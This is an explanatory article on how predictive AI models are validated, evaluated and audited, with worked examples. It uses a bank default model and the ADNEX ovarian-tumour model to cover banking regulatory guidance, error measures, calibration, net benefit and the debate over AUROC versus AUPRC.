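# Validation, evaluation and external auditing of predictive AI models

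## What do validation, evaluation and external audit each mean?

A predictive AI model uses data about a case to estimate an unknown or future outcome, such as whether a patient has sepsis, whether a borrower will stop repaying, or whether a benefit claim contains an error. These models range from short regression equations to large neural networks, but people use them in much the same way. They read the estimate and act on it by starting antibiotics, refusing a loan or opening an investigation. Because a wrong estimate can do harm, hospitals, banks and governments have developed several ways to check these models.

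Validation means checking whether a model is fit for a stated use. Evaluation is broader and includes any measurement of how a model performs or what effects its use has. An external audit is an examination against stated criteria by a party independent of the model's developer and user. Statisticians, software engineers, bankers and accountants use these words in different ways, so it helps to first see the checks applied to a single model.

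### One loan model from start to finish

Suppose a Canadian bank wants a model that estimates the probability that a personal loan applicant will default within two years. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), describes in detail who does what in such a case. It will apply from May 2027.

The model owner, here the consumer lending department, coordinates all work on the model throughout its life. It starts by writing down what the model is for, which loans it covers and how staff will use its estimates. The developer, a team of data scientists, then collects records of old loans, chooses a method, fits the model, tests it and documents its assumptions and limits. The bank now has evaluation results that show how well the model works, but only the people who built the model have looked at them.

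The next step is validation, which OSFI calls model review. OSFI expects it to be independent of development, although the reviewer may work for the same bank. The reviewer checks whether the old loans resemble the applications the bank receives now, whether the method makes sense, and whether the estimates are good enough for personal lending. The reviewer then sends the findings and a recommendation to the model approver, often a risk committee, which makes the decision. The committee may approve a model with known weaknesses if other safeguards compensate for them or if the people involved can justify the use. For example, if the reviewer finds very few self-employed borrowers in the data, the committee might approve the model for salaried applicants only and have a human underwriter assess the others.

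Technical staff then install the model in the bank's live systems and test it again there, because a field that held monthly income in the old records may hold annual income in the new feed. Loan officers start using the model, and the owner monitors it from then on, which means evaluating it repeatedly under rules for what happens when results worsen. The owner compares actual defaults with predictions and watches for changes in who applies. If the results breach a limit the bank set in advance, the model goes back to the reviewer. Eventually the bank retires the model, perhaps after repeated breaches or because loan officers override it too often, and keeps it for a while as a fallback.

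The bank's internal auditors do not take part in this work. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank regulators issued in April 2026, internal audit examines whether the bank's practices for managing models are rigorous and whether staff follow them, and generally does not repeat validation. An internal auditor of the loan model would ask for the reviewer's report, check that the reviewer did not answer to the head of the development team, and find out whether the live system sends self-employed applicants to an underwriter.

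An external auditor has no part in building or using the model. If the bank publicly claims that its model predicts default equally well for men and women, the auditor obtains the loan records, measures the errors for each sex, and reports whether the claim holds.

### The four checks compared

| | Validation | Evaluation | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Is the model fit for this use? | How does the model perform, or what does its use bring about? | Do the organisation's own controls on models work? | Does the model, or its owner's claim about it, meet stated criteria? |
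| **Who asks** | A reviewer independent of the developer, on the staff or hired | Anyone, including the developer | The organisation's audit function, or a firm acting for it | A party independent of developer and user |
| **When** | Normally before first use, then after changes | At any stage | On the audit function's schedule | When a law, a regulator or a client calls for it |
| **Evidence** | Design documents, data, the developer's tests, fresh tests | Predictions set against outcomes, trials, interviews with users | Policies, validation reports, approvals, system logs | Records, documents, interviews and tests, as far as access allows |
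| **Document** | A validation report with a recommendation | Test results, a research paper or a monitoring report | A report to management and the board | An audit report or certificate, sometimes public |
| **Who can stop the model** | The approver, on the strength of the report | The owner or approver, if the results persuade them | Management or the board | The owner, or a regulator or court with power over it |

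*Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats evaluation as the broader term and validation as one type of evaluation, with a particular goal. Testing is a method of evaluation that follows a specified and repeatable procedure, so interviewing loan officers about a model would be evaluation but not testing. NIST also separates validation from verification, which checks whether a product meets the specification its builders received. A mortgage-default model that exactly matched the vendor's contract would pass verification, but it would fail validation if the bank meant to use it on credit-card customers.

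These definitions are not settled. In August 2026, NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* and asked readers how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

Evaluations also differ in where their criteria come from. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, distinguishes two cases. An evaluator can check the owner's claims about a system, which suits a yes-or-no finding and, in commerce, can lead to remedies under consumer protection law. Or the evaluator can apply criteria that do not depend on those claims, such as whether the outputs discriminate unlawfully. A bank that claims very little about its system would do well on the first kind of check, which is a good reason to do the second as well.

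The last row of the table matters most in practice. A reviewer may understand a model's faults better than anyone else in the bank and still have no power to withdraw it. The Federal Reserve addresses this with the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a problem, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. An external auditor usually has the independence but lacks the standing, and so depends on others to act on the report. The exception is an auditor who can keep a product off the market by withholding a certificate that the law requires before sale.

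"Internal audit" has a second meaning outside banking. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes internal audits of AI systems as including quality checks on source code, training data and models before release. A bank would call much of that validation. The paper also reports that outsiders seldom regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations rarely publish the results. This is a fair complaint about audits meant to reassure the public, but it has less force when the purpose is to find faults early. The paper points out that an external audit after launch may come too late to prevent some of the harm.

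### Validation sets, external data and outside parties

In machine learning, a "validation set" is data for tuning a model. Developers commonly split their data into three parts. They fit many candidate versions of the model on the first part, compare them on the second (the validation set), and measure the best one on the third (the test set). If the loan team tries forty versions and keeps the one with the highest validation score, that score will tend to be too high, because it reflects luck as well as merit. In medicine and in ordinary speech, validating a model usually means testing the finished product. A claim that a model "reached 92% in validation" could therefore refer to an inflated score from the middle of development or to a proper test at the end.

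Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, read 201 papers on deep learning for medical images that used the word for some step of development. "Validation" meant tuning alone in 118 papers (58.7%), testing alone in 74 (36.8%), and both in 9 (4.5%). Most of the papers dated from 2018, but the word is still used in both senses. *The role of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis of traumatic brain injury*, a systematic review from 2026, uses "validation" for the middle part of a three-way data split and, in the same paragraph, "external validation" for a test on data from other institutions.

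One remedy is to drop the word "validation". *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, uses "evaluation data" for the data used to measure a finished model's performance. It also says that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model." Taken literally, this would make much of the validation paperwork in banking meaningless, but it is right in the sense that validation concerns a stated use. Calling a model "validated" without naming that use leaves out essential information.

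In "external validation", the word "external" describes the data. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines an external validation study as one that measures a model's performance on people from a different place, time or setting than the development data. Internal validation uses data from the same population as the development data, for instance by holding back a random fifth of the records. The paper's example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the external validation used data from 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019.

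In "external audit", the word "external" describes the people doing the audit, while in "external validation" it describes the data. Either can be external without the other. If a bank's developers build a loan model on borrowers in Ontario and then test it on borrowers in Quebec, they have carried out an external validation without involving an outsider. If an independent auditor re-runs the model on Ontario records that the developers held back, the auditor is external but the data are not. The auditor might confirm every figure in the developers' report without learning how well the model predicts for borrowers in Quebec.

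ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies an audit as internal when an outside firm conducts it on the organisation's behalf, so hiring an accountancy firm does not by itself make an audit external. It classifies an audit by a customer as external and calls it a second-party audit. If a bank audits the software vendor whose model it is going to use, the audit is external under ISO's definition but not under the stricter one, because a future user of the model is not independent of it.

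Regulators differ on whether monitoring is part of validation. The Federal Reserve lists ongoing monitoring as one of three components of validation, alongside conceptual soundness and the comparison of outputs with real outcomes. OSFI lists review and monitoring as separate stages of a model's life, though a reviewer may assess monitoring results as part of periodic validation. The same quarterly report on loan defaults could therefore count as validation in New York and as monitoring in Toronto. It is still useful to distinguish monitoring from review before launch, because a bank can't substitute one for the other. Before launch, a reviewer has to judge from old loans whether the model will work, whereas the people who monitor it later can see whether it is working.

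### Counting the errors of a flagging decision

Whoever does the checking will sooner or later have to count mistakes. Take 1,000 past borrowers whose loans have run their course, 100 of whom defaulted. The bank runs their original applications through the model and flags every borrower whose estimated probability of default is 20% or more. This cut-off is the threshold: the score at or above which the bank flags a case for action. It flags 150 borrowers, and 70 of them turn out to be defaulters. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

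| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 70 true positives | 80 false positives | 150 |
| **Not flagged** | 30 false negatives | 820 true negatives | 850 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the bank flagged the case. A false positive is a borrower whom the bank flagged but who repaid, and a false negative is a defaulter whom it failed to flag. Four common measures follow from the table:

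- **Sensitivity** is the share of defaulters whom the bank flagged: 70 / 100 = 70%. Machine learning papers call it recall.
- **Specificity** is the share of repaying borrowers whom the bank did not flag: 820 / 900 = 91.1%. The remaining 8.9% is the false positive rate.
- **Positive predictive value**, or PPV, is the share of flagged borrowers who defaulted: 70 / 150 = 46.7%. Machine learning papers call it precision. The remaining 53.3% is the false discovery rate.
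- **Accuracy** is the share of all borrowers whom the bank sorted correctly: (70 + 820) / 1,000 = 89%.

An error rate depends on which group is used as the denominator. The bank flagged 150 people, 80 of whom repaid. Those 80 are about 9% of the 900 borrowers who repaid, so the bank can truthfully say that it wrongly flags fewer than one in ten good borrowers. A critic can also truthfully say that more than half of the people the bank flags would have repaid, because 80 is about 53% of 150.

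The count also requires loans that the bank made. Once the bank starts refusing everyone it flags, it never learns which of them would have repaid, so it can no longer count the false positives.

If the bank lowers the threshold from 20% to 10%, it flags another 100 borrowers, of whom 15 defaulted and 85 repaid. True positives rise from 70 to 85 and false negatives fall from 30 to 15, while false positives rise from 80 to 165 and true negatives fall from 820 to 735. Sensitivity rises to 85%, but specificity drops to 81.7%, PPV to 34% and accuracy to 82%. The model and its estimate for each borrower have not changed. A report that gives a model's sensitivity without the threshold is therefore incomplete, because sensitivity depends on the threshold the bank chooses as well as on the quality of the model.

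Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how much each type of error costs the bank. Lowering it found 15 more defaulters but added 85 false positives, or about 5.7 for each extra defaulter. Accuracy fell because it weights both errors equally, but a lender may lose far more on a default than on a good customer turned away. Van Calster and colleagues show how a threshold reflects the relative harm of the two errors. Acting at a probability of *t* means accepting up to (1 − *t*) / *t* false positives for each true positive, which is four at a threshold of 20% and nine at 10%. The change is therefore worthwhile for a bank willing to accept nine, but not for one willing to accept only four.

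For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be based on the decision at hand, not chosen to maximise a statistical score. People can reasonably disagree about where to set it. When clinicians from several countries discussed ADNEX, which informs the choice between conservative and more extensive surgery, their thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer treated that way, compared with up to 1.5 at a 40% threshold.

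## Which measures of error can be trusted?

A bank can score well on accuracy without a model. In the example of the 1,000 borrowers, the bank's model classified 89% correctly at a threshold of 20%. If the bank had flagged nobody, it would have been wrong about the 100 defaulters and right about the other 900, giving it an accuracy of 90%, which is higher than the model's even though it would have found no defaulters.

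Accuracy becomes more misleading as the outcome gets rarer. If one borrower in a hundred defaults, a model that flags nobody is 99% accurate. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), who study the detection of side effects from medicines, warn in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* that a model that looks for rare events can appear accurate but have little practical value.

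### How prevalence changes what a flag means

Positive predictive value (PPV) helps a loan officer or a doctor judge how seriously to take a flag, but it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all cases that have the condition.

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and a clinic applies it to 1,000 people. If half of them have the disease, the clinic flags 300 of the 500 sick people and 50 of the 500 healthy ones. The PPV, the share of flagged people who are sick, is 300 / 350, or about 86%. If only 3% have the disease, the clinic flags 18 of the 30 sick people and 97 of the 970 healthy ones, and the PPV falls to 18 / 115, or about 16%. Accuracy, however, rises from 75% to 89%, because the model is right more often about healthy people than about sick people, and there are more healthy people in the second case.

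The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Many predictive models, including those behind sepsis alerts and fraud checks, are used to detect something uncommon. A developer who tests a fraud model on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent claims will therefore report a higher positive predictive value (PPV) than a welfare office is likely to see. The office can estimate its PPV more realistically by putting its own rate of fraud into the formula, provided the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same for its own claims.

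### Ranking cases and estimating probabilities

Sensitivity, specificity and PPV describe a model at one threshold, while AUROC describes how well it ranks cases across all thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a random case with the condition gets a higher score than a random case without it. For example, 100 defaulters and 900 borrowers who repaid form 90,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repaying borrower. An AUROC of 0.80 means the defaulter has the higher score in 72,000 of them. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

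The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. In the loan example, two points on the curve are a sensitivity of 70% with a false positive rate of 8.9%, and a sensitivity of 85% with a false positive rate of 18.3%.

ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, ranked patients well in its external validation on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Its AUROC was 0.91. But AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, as Van Calster and colleagues show by imagining that someone divides every ADNEX probability by 100. The order of the women would be the same, so the AUROC would still be 0.91. But a woman with an estimated risk of 90% would now have an estimate of 0.9%, and surgeons who trusted it would advise her against the extensive operation she probably needs.

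There is therefore no AUROC above which a model counts as useful. In *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, Pinker (2018) discussed a model that predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 95%. He wrote that researchers generally consider such a figure good, but that its meaning for clinical practice is unclear.

Dividing predicted probabilities by 100 destroys their calibration, which is their agreement with observed frequencies. Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last.

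Mean calibration requires only that the average estimate match the prevalence. ADNEX did not meet this requirement, because its estimates for the 894 women add up to about 353 expected cancers and there were 434, a ratio of observed to expected cases of 1.23. The requirement is also weak, because a model can meet it even if its individual estimates are useless. For example, if a bank estimates a 5% risk of default for half its borrowers and 15% for the other half, and 10% of each half default, the average estimate is exactly right.

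Weak calibration also requires the estimates to have the right spread, which is measured by the calibration slope. The slope is 1 when the spread is right and below 1 when the estimates are too extreme, meaning too high for the people at highest risk and too low for those at lowest risk. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.05), so its spread was about right.

Moderate calibration means that among people with an estimated risk of 20%, about 20% have the condition, and likewise for every other estimate. It is usually checked with a calibration plot, which shows the observed frequency against the estimated risk, with the diagonal marking where the two are equal. ADNEX's curve was almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated risk for nearly all kinds of patient, by about nine percentage points on average. Several measures summarize the plot in a single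 number, but they don't show where the estimates are wrong or whether they are too high or too low.

Strong calibration requires correct probabilities for every combination of patient characteristics. No one can achieve this in practice, but researchers can partly check for it by drawing separate calibration plots for subgroups, as Van Calster and colleagues did for women before and after menopause.

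A well-calibrated model can still be unhelpful. If 10% of the bank's 1,000 borrowers defaulted and the bank had given every borrower a 10% risk, its estimates would be moderately calibrated. But its AUROC would be 0.5, which means it ranked borrowers no better than chance, so evaluators need to check ranking and calibration separately.

### From the costs of errors to net benefit

Calibration matters most when someone acts on the estimate at a threshold, because the right threshold follows from the costs of the two errors only if the probabilities are correct. Let *B* be the benefit of flagging a case that has the condition, compared with missing it, and let *H* be the harm of flagging a case that lacks it. For a case with probability *p*, flagging brings an average benefit of *pB* and an average harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. Flagging is worthwhile when the first is larger. The threshold *t* is the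 point where they are equal:

*t* / (1 − *t*) = *H* / *B*

For ADNEX, experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, which makes *H* / *B* equal to 1/9. At this ratio, the benefit of extensive surgery on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of unnecessary extensive surgery, so a surgeon can accept up to nine false positives for each true positive.

Some researchers skip this reasoning and choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important and, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, takes the prevalence as the best threshold. In the ADNEX data the prevalence was 49%, higher than any threshold the clinicians they consulted thought reasonable.

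Once the threshold is fixed, the same ratio of costs can be used to score the decisions. Net benefit is the share of true positives minus a penalty for false positives:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and N is the number of cases. At a threshold of 20%, the loan model has 70 true positives and 80 false positives, and the weight on false positives is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Its net benefit is 0.07 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.05. Flagging nobody scores 0, and flagging everybody scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.125. The model therefore has a higher net benefit than flagging nobody, although flagging nobody had higher accuracy.

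The reversal occurs because accuracy treats the two errors as equally costly. If they are, the weight is 1 and the model's net benefit is 0.07 − 0.08 = −0.01, which matches the one percentage point by which it lost on accuracy. Accuracy is the right measure for a bank that loses as much by refusing a good customer as by lending to a defaulter, but such a bank would set its threshold at 50% rather than 20%.

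For ADNEX at 10%, the counts were as follows.

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated risk 10% or more** | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| **Estimated risk below 10%** | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| **Total** | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity was 95.4%, specificity 64.3% and PPV 71.6%. Net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.443. This number means little unless it is compared with what surgeons could do without a model. Operating conservatively on everyone gives a net benefit of 0, and operating extensively on everyone gives 434/894 − (460/894) × (1/9) = 0.428.

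ADNEX has a higher net benefit than extensive surgery for all, but by only 0.014, equivalent to about 14 more true positives per 1,000 women with no increase in false positives. The model spares 296 women an unnecessary extensive operation and misses 20 cancers. If missing one cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary extensive operations, sparing 296 women is worth finding about 33 cancers, which leaves a net gain of 13 among the 894 women. The AUROC of 0.91 does not show how small this advantage is. Operating extensively on everyone was already a fairly good policy, because nearly half the women had cancer and missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary extensive operation.

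A surgeon who worries more about unnecessary operations would choose a higher threshold and get a different comparison. Decision curve analysis accounts for this by plotting net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both default policies at every threshold between 5% and 40%.

### Measures that favour wrong probabilities

A measure is proper if no wrong set of probabilities can score better on average than the correct one. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), is proper. Lower scores are better. If a borrower's true probability of default is 30%, an estimate of 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and an estimate of 0% gives 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. In general, if the true probability is *q* and the estimate is *p*, the expected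 score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

Without the squaring, the correct estimate has the larger expected absolute difference, 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the estimate of 0%. A developer who picked models by mean absolute error would therefore prefer the one that puts this borrower's risk at 0%.

The Brier score is strictly proper because only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected value. AUROC and net benefit are semi-proper, meaning that wrong probabilities can score as well as the correct ones but not better. For example, dividing ADNEX's estimates by 100 doesn't change its AUROC.

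Van Calster and colleagues show the practical effect by correcting ADNEX's calibration. They fitted a simple regression that adjusts each of the model's estimates without changing how the women rank by estimated risk, then recalculated every measure.

| | Original ADNEX | Recalibrated ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| **Observed / expected cancers** | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| **Brier score (lower is better)** | 0.133 | 0.118 |
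| **Accuracy at 10%** | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| **F1 at 10%** | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| **Sensitivity at 10%** | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| **Specificity at 10%** | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| **Net benefit at 10%** | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Correction improved the model's probabilities but lowered its accuracy by ten points, so anyone choosing between the two versions by accuracy would keep the one with the wrong probabilities. The rates in the table imply that the corrected model flags 118 more women, 13 with cancer and 105 without. That is about eight extra false positives for each extra cancer. A 10% threshold allows nine, so net benefit rises slightly.

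A simulation in the same paper produces a larger gap. The researchers generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people from a known formula, so that they knew everyone's true probability, and then distorted these probabilities in various ways. At a threshold of 10%, the true probabilities had an accuracy of 41%. One distorted version, which cut every probability below 50% to a tenth of its value and pushed the rest towards 100%, had an accuracy of 74%. Its net benefit was 0.096, compared with 0.231 for the true probabilities.

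Van Calster and colleagues assessed whether each of 32 measures is proper and whether it has a clear purpose, meaning that it either describes only statistical performance or correctly accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, fourteen met one, and the F1 score met neither.

| What the measures describe | Passed both tests | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
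| **Ranking** | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve; area under part of the ROC curve |
| **Calibration** | Observed/expected ratio, calibration intercept and slope, three summaries of the calibration plot | None |
| **Closeness of estimates to outcomes** | Brier score, log-likelihood and five relatives | Discrimination slope, mean absolute error |
| **Classification at a threshold** | None | Accuracy, F1, sensitivity, specificity, PPV and six others |
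| **Value of the decisions** | Net benefit, standardised net benefit, expected cost | None |

F1 is popular in machine learning as a replacement for accuracy when the condition is rare. It combines PPV and sensitivity into one number, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of false negatives. For the loan model at the 20% threshold, this gives 140 / 250 = 0.56. The formula leaves out true negatives, so F1 depends on which outcome is called positive. If the bank calls repayment the "positive" outcome instead of default, the same decisions on the same borrowers have an F1 of 1,640 / 1,750 = 0.94. F1 also doesn't account for the bank's costs. Lowering the threshold to 10% cuts F1 from 0.56 to 0.49, even if the bank is willing to accept nine false positives for each defaulter it catches.

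Sensitivity, specificity and PPV are poor measures for choosing between models, since a clinic can reach a sensitivity of 100% by flagging every patient. They are still useful for describing what happened at a threshold, and Van Calster and colleagues accept them if researchers report sensitivity with specificity, or PPV with negative predictive value, its counterpart for unflagged cases.

The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), a Viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, keeps the earlier version's count and its recommendation that every study report four things: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the estimates for people with and without the condition. The advice is for models that support medical decisions, and it excludes tasks in which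 true negatives have no clear meaning, such as finding lesions in an image. It should also suit lending, where a bank can put a price on both kinds of error.

### The dispute over rare outcomes

The low rating of the precision-recall curve is the most disputed part of this verdict. The curve plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. Many researchers prefer the area under this curve (AUPRC) to AUROC when the condition is rare. A model that ranks cases at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so the baseline is 0.5 in a balanced dataset and 0.01 when 1% of cases are positive.

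Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for this preference in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated a model on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases, and then on 1,000 positive and 10,000 negative ones. The ROC curve was the same both times, so it did not show the drop in PPV. At the point on the curve where the model found 500 of the positives, false positives rose from 160 to 1,600 and PPV fell from about 75% to about 25%.

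Saito and Rehmsmeier also argue that AUROC can miss differences at the top of the ranking. They built two models with the same AUROC of 0.8, one of which placed many more true cases among its highest scores. That model had the higher AUPRC, and it is clearly better for an investigator who can look at only the first fifty names on a list. The two measures can also disagree on real data. They tested tools that search a worm's genome for a type of small gene, with 111 true genes among more than 13,000 candidates. The tool with the highest AUROC (0.886) had an AUPRC of 0.054, while a tool with an AUROC of 0.772 had an AUPRC of 0.106.

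Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, ran similar simulations and drew the opposite conclusion. They held a model's skill constant and varied the ratio of positives to negatives from 1:1 to 1:99. AUROC stayed the same, as it should if it measures skill, while AUPRC changed drastically. They argue that the ROC curve hides no information, because anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate PPV from a point on the curve. AUPRC depends on both the model's skill and the prevalence, and they found that neither subtracting the prevalence nor dividing by it separates the two. A hospital therefore can't use AUPRC to compare a model tested where 2% of patients have a disease with one tested where 10% do.

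Richardson and colleagues show that AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so long as the added negatives resemble the existing ones. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a 2021 systematic review that endorses AUPRC, is therefore wrong to say that AUROC depends on prevalence too. AUROC does rise if the added negatives are easy to recognise. A bank could raise its model's AUROC by including applicants whom no one would expect to default, and AUPRC would barely change. This is a weakness of AUROC, but it comes from the choice of cases and not from the rarity of the outcome.

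*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives how the two measures differ mathematically. AUROC is 1 minus the false positive rate averaged over thresholds set at each positive case's score. AUPRC averages over the same thresholds but first divides each false positive rate by the share of all cases that score above that threshold. This share is small near the top of the ranking, so AUPRC gives more weight to false positives there.

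Suppose the loan model ranks a repaying borrower just above a defaulter, and a developer fixes the mistake by swapping them. AUROC rises by 1/90,000 wherever the two are in the ranking, while AUPRC rises more if they are near the top. The choice between the measures should therefore depend on which mistakes matter, and the rarity of the outcome alone is no reason to prefer either. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for tasks such as picking a few promising molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where false positives are costly. They recommend AUROC for early cancer screening, because the cancers that doctors miss are those with low scores. They also show that selecting models by AUPRC can favour groups in which the condition is more common.

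The belief that AUPRC is simply better for rare outcomes has little support in the literature. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim. The most common citation is a 2006 paper in which Davis and Goadrich say that the precision-recall curve can be more informative but do not recommend preferring the area under it.

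*Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction*, from 2026, still calls AUPRC essential. Its example is a set of models that predicted the status of HER2, a protein used to guide breast cancer treatment. Their AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 looks passable, but AUPRC was only 0.41 to 0.45, with about 21% of the slides positive. At the default threshold, the models found just 7% to 8% of the positive cases. This low sensitivity is the most worrying result, and changing the threshold would change it without affecting AUPRC. The example therefore supports reporting results at the threshold doctors will use more than it supports reporting AUPRC.

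Other researchers report both AUROC and a measure based on the precision-recall curve. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, also from 2026, uses AUROC to describe how well a model ranks all patients and average precision, a close relative of AUPRC, to describe how well it concentrates true cases among its most confident predictions. Using both is reasonable within one dataset, where even Richardson and colleagues call the precision-recall curve highly informative.

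Defenders of AUROC disagree about how to evaluate a model when only its top-ranked cases matter. Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the area under the first part of the ROC curve, up to a false positive rate of 10%. Van Calster and colleagues reject such partial areas, because the false positive rate that a user should tolerate depends on prevalence and on how harmful each kind of error is. An example from Richardson and colleagues supports this objection. They imagine a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 candidate antibodies. If nearly all the candidates are negatives, a false positive rate of 10% means almost 10,000 false positives, so the partial area covers far more candidates than the researcher can test. The PPV among the top 100 would directly measure the share of tested antibodies that are true positives.

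When an outcome is rare, positive cases are scarce, and no choice of measure fixes that. According to *Resolving power* (2023), a comparison of measures that do not depend on a threshold, a precision-recall curve from a small sample with few positives estimates the true curve imprecisely. AUROC and calibration plots need enough positives too. The early guidance was to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group, and Van Calster and colleagues note that more specific calculations now exist. For a condition that affects one person in a hundred, even the old minimum requires data on 10,000 to 20,000 people.

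## What does a validator check before a model is used?

Before a bank uses a model, a validator checks whether the developer calculated a sensible performance measure on the right borrowers and whether the model suits its intended use. Banks have the most developed validation practice, partly because US regulators have published guidance on it since 2000. The best-known text is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks. In April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is shorter and looser, but the 2011 text still describes the work of validation better.

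### A loan model goes through validation

Suppose a US bank has built the two-year default model from the earlier examples and plans to flag anyone at 20% or more.

The validator begins with the statement of purpose. "Predicts default" is too vague to check, because it doesn't specify which loans the model covers, how many missed payments count as a default, or what happens to an applicant the model flags. If the marketing department also wants to use the estimates to decide who receives loan offers, that is a different use, because the model learned from people who applied for loans and most people on a mailing list have not.

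The purpose also affects how much validation a model needs. Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its exposure (how much business depends on its output) and its purpose. The bank weighs materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which rises with complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data. A model used to decide on $2 billion of loans needs a thorough review. For one that forecasts how many customers will phone on Monday, the bank might only record that the model exists and monitor its results.

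Validators next check the data. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes the routine checks, drawing on more than a decade of experience under SR 11-7. Validators look for missing incomes, credit scores outside the possible range, and dates in inconsistent formats. They also examine extreme values one by one and remove only the errors, since an income of $2 million may be a typing error or may belong to a rich customer.

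A harder problem is that the old loans may not represent the people who will apply. Suppose the bank used to refuse everyone with a credit score below 600. It then has no record of how such people repay, and the model's estimates for them are guesses based on how safer borrowers behaved. Cleaning the data can't fix this, so the validator can only report the problem and perhaps recommend that the bank keep the old cut-off.

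The validator then assesses conceptual soundness: whether the model's design makes sense and whether the developer has good evidence for the choices behind it. Suppose the estimated risk falls as income rises to $90,000, but increases with income above that. There may be a reason for this, or the model may have learned it from forty unusual borrowers. The validator asks the developer to explain the pattern, counts the borrowers it is based on, and compares the model with a simpler alternative.

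This is easier if the developer has restricted the model's form. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend models that add up separate effects:

f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₗ(xⱼ, xₗ)

Here g₀ is an average, each gⱼ is the effect of one input, such as income, and each gⱼₗ is the extra effect of two inputs together, such as high debt and a short job history. A validator can plot every term and look for odd ones. A model made of hundreds of decision trees with no such restriction is much harder to read. It may also cause legal trouble, because US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Sudjianto and Zhang cite a 2022 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circular telling lenders that using an opaque algorithm does not excuse them from this duty.

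Machine learning models often have no economic theory for a validator to assess. SR 26-2 accepts that for some models, comparing them with other models or measuring how each input affects the estimate may be more practical than reviewing the theory.

Validators can also rebuild the model with a different random seed (the number that starts a computer's random choices) or a different sample of loans. If many applicants cross the 20% threshold while the AUROC stays at 0.80, the model's overall performance is stable, but some people's loan decisions depend on which seed or sample was used.

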